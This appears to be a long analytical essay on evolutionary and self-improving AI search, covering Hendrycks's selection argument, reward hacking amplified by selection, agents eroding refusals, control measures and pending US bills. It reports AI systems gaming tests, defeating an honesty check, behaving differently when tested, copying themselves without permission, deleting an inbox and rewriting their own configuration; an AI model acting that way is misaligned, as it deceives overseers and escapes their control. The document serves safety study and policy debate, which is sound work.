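Some investors think such systems are worth a great deal. Recursive raised $650 million in early funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a statement by GV, a venture capital firm that co-led the investment. GV argues that AI is code and can now write code, so connecting the two lets AI improve itself repeatedly. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* describes a later agreement under which Recursive and Amazon's cloud business plan to build infrastructure for automated research.

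These are large sums for a company whose first public results were three benchmark records, but small compared with spending at the leading companies. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Recursive's $650 million would cover that usage for about a thousand researchers for one year. The investment shows that informed people expect open-ended search to become valuable, but not that it already is, since investors could profit even if they thought success unlikely, provided the pay-off was big enough.

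Sakana AI is taking a similar approach with less computing power. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announces the company's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo and argues that Japan should not try to match the largest computing clusters. The lab will instead look for methods that need few trials, building on the company's evolutionary work. That work includes DiscoPOP, a 2024 algorithm for training models on preferences. A language model discovered and wrote the algorithm within an evolutionary loop.

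If Sakana is right, evolutionary methods could matter most to developers who cannot afford to compete on scale. Its main example of efficiency is ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing result, which depended partly on hints in the prompt. Sakana has not yet shown that such methods can produce a model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also reports that, in two years of building these systems, evolutionary loops drifted away from familiar data, changes passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents found ways around their constraints.

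## Does selection among AI systems favour traits nobody asked for?

Sakana AI's agents found ways around their constraints without being asked to. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) expects much worse traits to spread. He argues that competition will expose AI systems to natural selection, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

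### From competition to selfishness

The argument begins with Lewontin's three conditions, which Hendrycks calls variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Retention occurs because developers copy code and reuse data, so new systems resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch as a case of retention if it inherits a successful architecture. Fitness differs because people copy, imitate and deploy some systems more than others.

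Hendrycks then argues that selection favours selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more cubs of its own, so genes for killing cubs spread. Similarly, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. Its owner gains an advantage, and competitors copy the agent. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown to spread in the same way, unless companies and governments coordinate to limit the competition.

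Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them does not by itself show that selection favours traits nobody asked for. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example of evolution outside biology. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because the older browser had become slow and unreliable, so selection gave users more of what they wanted.

His definition of selfishness is also broad. An agent that takes over a task and leaves somebody unemployed often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, also counts AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Selection could easily favour selfishness in this broad sense without favouring deception or resistance to shutdown, the traits that would most directly threaten human control.

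### Who chooses the survivors?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich give the fullest reply. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but compare it to domestication. Engineers make large, planned changes instead of small random ones, and companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Above all, people choose which systems to keep developing and can choose docile ones, just as breeders select the animals they want even when breeding is fiercely competitive.

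Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people set the coding benchmarks that decide which agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive have offspring. An agent in that archive gains nothing by hoarding computer time or resisting deletion unless this raises its test score, but cheating on the test does raise it. We should therefore expect such an archive to produce agents that game their tests rather than agents with a drive to survive. That would change if agents could edit the rules for choosing parents, which they can't do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent could then spread without scoring well.

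In a market, no single person or company decides which traits are selected for. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, although nobody had asked for them. Müller and colleagues think that freely downloadable models are moving AI towards ecosystem scenarios. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement and attackers for offensive skill.

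Boudry replies that breeding does not require a central plan, since thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes shaped crops and dogs without one. Differing tastes also make it less likely that every lineage will develop the same bad trait. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he blames the company's aims rather than blind evolution, as he would with cigarettes.

Boudry is right that market selection isn't blind, but buyers can select only on what they notice. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation, another risky technology that companies developed under competition. Flying became very safe partly because crashes are public and regulators investigate them. An agent that hides its mistakes gives buyers no such warning, and buyers may not care if an agent harms somebody else. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that even breeders can test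 complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is a risk but notes that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing genetics. But a badly chosen agent with access to a company's computers can do far more damage than a badly bred dog.

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would undergo real natural selection, and that this would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without permission, though they say evolution did not produce this ability. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than the end of the world.

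Hendrycks's argument is strongest for systems that reproduce by themselves and weakest for a laboratory's archive. In a market, its strength depends largely on how much a system's apparent quality can differ from its real quality. An archive has the same problem whenever its evaluator is flawed.

### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose a candidate's score is

$$S=Q+E,$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $E$ is an independent error. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score's standard deviation is then $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any candidate's lead:

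$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S]=\tfrac12 S.$$

The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 above the average, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is luck.

This kind of error does limited harm, because the winner is still much better than average. Repeated testing also helps. If the developer uses the same total of 1,000 tests to try 250 candidates four times each, the winner's true quality rises to about 2.5. Offspring do not inherit the winner's luck. An exact copy of the original winner would score only about 2.3 on average, because its error is drawn afresh.

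An error that a candidate can exploit is different because the exploit is part of the candidate. The candidate gets the same inflated score every time, its offspring inherit the exploit, and later changes can enlarge it. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit that adds 10 points to its score without improving its quality. If a developer simply tests many candidates and picks the top scorer, the results are roughly as follows.

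| Candidates tested | Chance that at least one has the exploit | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.1 |

Searching through more candidates helps at first. Beyond a certain point it mostly finds the exploit, and the developer would have done better to stop at 100. Testing each candidate more times would not solve this, because the exploit works every time.

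This example involves only selection from a large sample. Evolution adds inheritance, which makes the problem worse. If candidates with the exploit leave twice as many offspring as the others, they can grow from one in 1,000 to half of the population in ten generations. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns of this in program search, where one hacked program can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is practically meaningless. Evolution can also build an exploit in stages if each stage raises the score a little, whereas independent sampling would have to find the whole exploit at once.

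### What searches have exploited

Evolution in software has a long record of such behaviour. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, simulated creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. In another, a researcher tried to weed out digital organisms that reproduced too fast, and the population evolved to behave differently during the test. The organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied these failures are but not how common.

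Searches guided by language models have the same problem. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a program to balance the work among a language model's "experts", parts of the network that each process some of the text. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Reward hacks were more frequent and subtler when the model guiding the search could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits.

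*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, which covers more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments by mathematicians, reports that programs sometimes raised their scores by returning a kind of answer that the evaluator was not designed to handle. AlphaEvolve's developers added an agent that looks for known weaknesses like this before a costly search begins.

Agents that edit themselves can also interfere with how people measure them. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem.

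The reward hacks that Recursive removed from the community's best entry are weak evidence about evolution, because people also worked on that entry. Recursive says that its three benchmarks suit automated research partly because developers can harden the benchmarks' evaluators against reward hacks. Recursive's success in filtering out hacks on these benchmarks may therefore not carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

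### Traits that the score ignores

A search can damage useful traits without exploiting anything, because the score does not include them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents still refused harmful requests after improving at ordinary work. They use "evolution" for any process in which an agent changes itself through experience, including keeping notes. The table gives the proportion of harmful coding requests that two of the agents refused.

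| What changed | Before | After | After, with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of strategies from earlier programming tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow, after 20 rounds of search | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The agent in the first row used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. It worked through a set of programming tasks three times and summarised what had helped. Its weights never changed, but adding these summaries to its prompt made it much more willing to write harmful code. Telling it to treat the summaries as references and make its own decision reversed only part of this effect.

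The second row is closer to an evolutionary search. An algorithm tried different workflows on harmless programming problems and kept the best one. That workflow made three attempts at each problem and tended to choose the most detailed, which is a sensible rule for ordinary programming. For a harmful request, the most detailed attempt may also be the most harmful, in which case the rule passes over a safer answer. Refusals became less frequent as a side effect, although nothing in the search rewarded harm.

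Some of the changes were sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began giving refunds whenever it expected them to please the customer. This was a single agent learning a bad lesson from its memory, so the change did not involve selection among a population.

The study also found that models gradually became less safe over 200 steps of training on their own puzzles with *Absolute Zero*, even though the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. But earlier research had found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too. Shao and colleagues' results show that safety can erode when nobody scores it. They do not show that evolutionary search erodes it faster than other methods, because the study did not compare it with another method that improved performance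 by the same amount.

### Is evolution worse than other optimisation?

Reward hacking is also common without evolution. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the earlier collection. Lehman and Clune worked on both. In one account, agents playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made them appear to succeed. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such surprises are a general feature of complex learning systems, not peculiar to evolution. Neither collection can show which methods lead to reward hacking most often.

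Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a controlled comparison of methods in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, with the same number of attempts for each method. They took 32 sets of real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and built a simulation of each set. A language model proposed strategies and the simulation scored the results, with no instruction to look for loopholes.

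| Method | Known loopholes rediscovered | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 79.3% |

Evolutionary search found about as many loopholes as independent sampling and fewer than reinforcement learning. It proposed the most severe exploits, but many depended on invented details and would not have worked. The study tested only one evolutionary method, which varied text while the model's weights stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning could change the weights, which probably explains some of its advantage.

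Evolution strategies (ES), which do change the weights, may be less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. In the short-answer experiment by Qiu and colleagues, reinforcement learning sometimes produced meaningless symbols instead of words when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. A larger penalty prevented this. ES earned a similar reward without any penalty, and none of its runs produced such answers.

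One possible reason is that ES favours weights whose noisy copies also score well. Suppose an exploit earns 1.0 in 30% of the copies and nothing in the rest. Its average is 0.3, so ES would favour an honest solution that earns 0.9 in nearly every copy. Reinforcement learning also picks each word partly at random during training, which gives it more chances to produce a symbol that breaks the reward. Qiu and colleagues say they still need direct evidence for their explanation. The experiment also covered only one model and one task, and some exploits may survive small changes to the weights as well as honest solutions do.

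Another advantage of program search is that people can read what it produces. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. The evaluator did not check whether programs kept to the memory limit, and evolution produced programs that exploited this. The researchers found the faulty code, fixed the evaluator and retested the corrected programs. In a later run they traced a second hack to iteration 1264, rejected that program and reported the one from iteration 1073 instead. They could not have found a hack by reading code if gradient descent had trained it into billions of weights.

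AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs in a run, many of them thousands of lines long, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, so few people will read them all. *Effective Harness Engineering* describes using a separate AI agent to inspect each program and prevent suspected hacks from becoming parents. This should remove many exploits, but it also selects for hacks that the inspector misses. If it catches nine hacks out of ten, the tenth may still have the highest score and leave the most offspring. Müller and colleagues make the same point about containing self-replicating AI, comparing imperfect controls to antibiotics that leave resistant bacteria alive. People also can't learn anything about a language model's weights by reading the code that calls it.

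When people control which AI systems reproduce, the evidence suggests that the main danger is strong optimisation of flawed scores, whatever the method. Replacing reinforcement learning with evolution would not remove that danger. It might reduce it for a while if evolution is the weaker optimiser, but the benefit would shrink as evolutionary methods improved. Evolution can also change things that gradient descent usually doesn't, such as an agent's tools, its memory and sometimes the code that tests it, so exploits can arise in more places.

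The selfish traits Hendrycks describes are a separate danger that does come from evolution. An agent that cheats on a benchmark spreads only while developers keep copying high scorers, and they can stop once they discover the cheating. If an agent could obtain computers and copy itself, it would no longer need developers to copy it. Selection would then directly favour agents that avoid detection and resist removal, even if the original developers had never rewarded either behaviour.

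## What should safety work prioritise if these methods become a main route?

For now, people run almost all evolutionary searches, so they can decide what a search may change and how to check its output. Some researchers who developed these methods warned early on that this would be difficult.

### Warnings from within the field

In his 2019 case for AI-generating algorithms, Clune warned of a sudden jump in ability, among other dangers. He imagined a scientist starting an experiment, going to sleep and waking to find that it had created sentient life. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first. Published searches have since improved agents in steps and often stalled, so there is no evidence of such a jump yet.

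Clune also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI that emerged from a search than over those of one they had built piece by piece. A simulated world of ruthless competition might produce intelligence quickly, but it might reward violence and deception. The resulting AI would probably be a black box, though he conceded that ordinary networks might be just as hard to understand by the time they became very powerful. He also worried that a search modelled on evolution could make simulated creatures suffer, if they could feel.

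Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended search is harder to control. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training the first two are usually close, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about what might eventually lead to something useful. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which isn't an obvious way to get intelligence, and the humans it produced then pursued goals other than these.

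The paper adds that some of this divergence may be welcome. If people cared only about leaving descendants, much of what they value, such as justice and creativity, would disappear. This view conflicts with the usual aim of safety researchers, who want an AI to keep the goals people gave it. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, and their examples are mixed. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia damaged wildlife without solving the intended problem. One experiment the paper proposes is to run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how much the copies diverge. If they diverge widely, testing the products of one run reveals little about the next.

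Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, turn the worry into an argument about safety certificates. Write $r(x)$ for the harm that an observer, at the time of the certificate, expects from a product $x$, and $\epsilon$ for the most harm the observer will accept. The certificate fails if the system later makes a product $x$, and after it a product $y$, with

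$$r(x)\le\epsilon<r(y).$$

The formula describes a failure in which a system makes an acceptable product and later an unacceptable one. It does not measure how often this happens, and a system could keep producing new things that are all harmless.

Sheth and colleagues use a definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues that has two conditions. The system's outputs must be novel, meaning that they become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable, meaning that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A single test before release is therefore poorly suited to an open-ended system. Repeated testing could keep up, though the testers may not learn fast enough.

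### What present safeguards assume

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that these tests become less useful as more capability comes from outside the model, through longer reasoning, better scaffolds or access to restricted data. Developers can't try every scaffold that outsiders will build, and once somebody publishes a good one, anyone can copy it.

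The DeepSWE results give a rough idea of how much a test could miss. A developer who tested GPT-6 Astra only at low reasoning effort with the basic scaffold would have missed the 13 points that an evolved scaffold added. But longer reasoning alone raised the basic scaffold's score by about as much. Thorough testing before release can therefore reveal much of what a search would add. Such testing works less well for an archive that keeps changing, because the agents people will eventually use don't exist when the testing is done.

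Governments often use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main thresholds and finds that none imposes obligations based on the compute used to run a model. The paper suggests that a model trained with only $10^{24}$ operations might reach a capability that would normally take $10^{26}$ if it samples many answers or reasons for longer.

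Adding search compute to the training total would not fix this. Suppose a search makes 25,600 attempts, each 20,000 tokens long, with a model that uses 30 billion parameters for every token. At about two operations per parameter per token, the search takes $3\times10^{19}$ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the EU threshold. A separate threshold low enough to cover this search would also cover a vast number of harmless jobs.

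The third safeguard is alignment training, which changes a model's weights to teach it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. Most searches over scaffolds leave the weights alone, but they change what the model reads and which tools it can use, and that can be enough to weaken the safeguard. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent, built with the software OpenClaw, that was told to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither case involved evolutionary search, but a search that edits prompts and memory could remove a safeguard in the same way.

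If developers train the next model on what a search finds, its alignment training can wear off. Shao and colleagues recommend a short round of safety training after a model has trained on its own data, and automated safety checks on any tools an agent makes or borrows. In a continuing search, developers would have to repeat both.

### Which precautions should come first?

Protecting the evaluator should come first, because selection amplifies its errors. At a minimum, the evaluator should run where candidates can't read or change it. It also helps to use one set of tests to guide the search, another to decide which finished agents people may use, and a third to check whether the search as a whole is going wrong. The results of the third set should never influence which candidates survive, or the search will favour cheats that this set misses. If the third set reveals an exploit, it is safer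 to repair the evaluator and restart from a point before the exploit appeared.

This work is worth doing even if evolutionary methods stay marginal, since reinforcement learning exploits flawed scores at least as well. But good hidden tests of long tasks take a lot of work to write, and they become less useful each time someone uses them to choose between agents.

The next priority is to limit what a system may edit. An agent can safely be allowed to edit the code it uses for its task freely if it runs in a sandbox. It should not be able to change the evaluator, the rules for choosing parents, its own permissions, the logs or the means of shutting it down. Important rules should also be enforced outside the prompt. If the email program itself had refused to delete anything without the user's confirmation, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

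The sandbox matters more in a search than in ordinary testing, because a search has to run its candidates to score them and so constantly runs agents that nobody has checked. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system is more dangerous when it acts directly on its surroundings, and suggest borrowing safe exploration methods from reinforcement learning. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this problem, in which the search has to find good solutions of some kinds without ever finding good solutions of forbidden kinds.

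Limits on what agents can edit about themselves are also useful without evolutionary methods, because ordinary agents can already rewrite their memory and settings. However, the hyperagents got better at making improvements partly because researchers let them edit a step they previously couldn't change, so a company that forbids such edits may fall behind one that allows them.

Developers should also test the descendants of an approved agent. Suppose each accepted edit has a 1% chance of breaking a particular safeguard that the score does not measure. After 50 edits, the chance that the safeguard is intact is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. After 100 edits, it is 37%. An old test result therefore becomes weak evidence of safety even when each edit is very likely to be harmless.

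Fully testing every agent would be impractical. To be 95% confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure, so an archive of 1,000 agents would need 300,000. Developers could reduce the number of tests by fully testing only the agents that people are about to use and those with many descendants, and giving the rest a short check. *SEABench* (2026), an early benchmark for this kind of work, follows agents over long periods as they revise their memory, skills and configuration, and tries to establish whether those revisions caused a given failure.

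Simple retesting is useful for any agent that keeps a memory or gains new tools, whether or not an archive produced it. Large programmes for testing whole archives make sense only if archives start to supply widely used agents.

Records of lineage make the other precautions easier. Suppose an agent misbehaves, its ancestor 64 edits earlier did not, and the fault persists once it appears. A developer can find the responsible edit in six tests by checking the version halfway between the two and then repeatedly halving the remaining range. The records then show which other agents inherited that edit. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to trace, because small early differences can send a search in a new direction and nobody can recreate the conditions exactly. Storing every version reduces this problem, because developers can inspect the search without rerunning it. An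 archive of programs may be easier to trace than a neural network, whose training blends millions of examples into the same weights. Tracing becomes much harder once developers train a model on the archive's output.

Every search should save each version and the name of its parent, since this takes very little effort. Fuller records would include the prompts, random seeds, evaluator version and any training data taken from the archive. Keeping these is worth the effort mainly if archives become important.

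Tracking search compute has the weakest case at present. A company can easily log how much computing its own searches use and how much each one improved the result, which would give early warning that search was becoming a main route. Tracking other people's searches is much harder. Goemans and colleagues consider having cloud companies verify customers' identities, scan some of their activity for signs of misuse, and look for unusual patterns of computing. They think these signals would work best together but see serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible methods for governing how people run models already have some commercial technology behind them. None is adequate against a capable state, and methods that depend on cloud companies are less effective when people run open models on their own machines. A dangerous search might also be too small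 to stand out, since a TTT-Discover run costs only about $500. Outside monitoring will be useful only if powerful searches turn out to need a lot of computing.

### Using open-ended search to find failures

Open-ended methods can also help safety researchers. Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. It sorts prompts into a grid by kind of harm and style of attack, and searches for the most effective prompt in each cell. Someone repairing a model needs to know as many of its different weaknesses as possible, not many versions of one trick. In Automated Capability Discovery, one model invents tasks to test what another can and can't do, which may reveal abilities that no existing benchmark covers.

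These tools can't show that a model is safe, since a cell may be empty only because the search missed an attack that works. People choose the kinds of harm on the grid, so a failure that nobody thought of may not have a cell. A collection of working attacks is also dangerous if it leaks. The methods are still worth developing even if evolution never trains a frontier model, because they work on models trained by gradient descent.

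### Build them, slow down or look elsewhere?

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune cites this kind of research in defence of his work. He also thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the dangers. Finally, he believes that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. Clune has a stake in this argument because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, but he also says he has lost sleep over the risks.

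The argument from safety tools is the weakest of the three, because researchers can use Rainbow Teaming without trying to build a system that improves itself. The argument from inevitability leaves out timing. Even if self-improving AI is certain to arrive eventually, a new company can make it arrive sooner, and a few more years of safety research might matter a great deal. Joining in makes things safer only if the benefit of the company's influence on how the technology develops outweighs the harm of speeding it up. Clune says that Recursive will prioritise safety and scale up that work as needed, but in his essay he doesn't name any test result that would make the company stop.

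Others want to slow the work down or forgo it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. They argue that the United States could start alone, because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and less to steal. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, goes further, calling autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

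Unlike a limit on training runs, a limit on capability covers search in principle. But slowing the training of new models would probably slow search too, because search results depend heavily on the model that writes the candidates. This would no longer hold if searches began to produce large gains from models that are already public, since nobody can recall those.

A third view is that safety researchers should concentrate on models trained by gradient descent and leave evolution aside. Goemans and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They reply that cheap improvements let more people reach dangerous abilities even if the highest level of ability stays the same. Both points are sound, but the first matters more today. Gradient descent gives models nearly all the abilities that a search can exploit, along with any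 tendency to deceive they may have, so most safety research should still be about trained models. Evaluators and limits on editing are a good place to start because they protect against problems in both kinds of system.

### Which rules cover search or self-modification?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the threshold is about speed, it would also cover an acceleration caused by evolutionary search. Companies can't easily compare such judgements because, as ABC News reports, some count any use of AI feedback in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only fully autonomous work.

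Members of Congress have proposed several laws, none of which has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, to be the strongest of the three main bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Testing before internal use would matter for an archive of agents that never leaves the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, keep a specified level of human oversight, and limit the inputs used to develop frontier models, which could plausibly include search compute. The government's emergency powers to halt development would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would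 instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how hard it is to write a definition that covers search. The July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so it would probably include training the weights by evolution strategies too. A start-up that only evolved agents around another company's model would not be a "frontier developer", because it would not have trained a frontier model. The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although they would need to lower it if search made smaller models dangerous.

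Two other bills more directly address self-improvement or its possible result, superintelligence. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop later models by themselves. Companies with federal testing agreements could be asked for internal figures, including how much AI work went ahead without human review. The bill would not limit self-improvement. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence.

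None of these provisions names evolutionary search, which is probably for the best. A company could avoid a rule that named it by describing its search as research by agents, and the two are often hard to tell apart. A better rule would require new tests whenever a system's abilities or behaviour change substantially, whatever the cause. The July version of FRONTIER comes close, because it calls for a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Adding a feature can count, so an evolved scaffold might too. Officials would have 180 days after the bill becomes law to write the detailed criteria, and they could specify whether changes to an agent's scaffold, memory or tools require new tests even when its weights stay the same.
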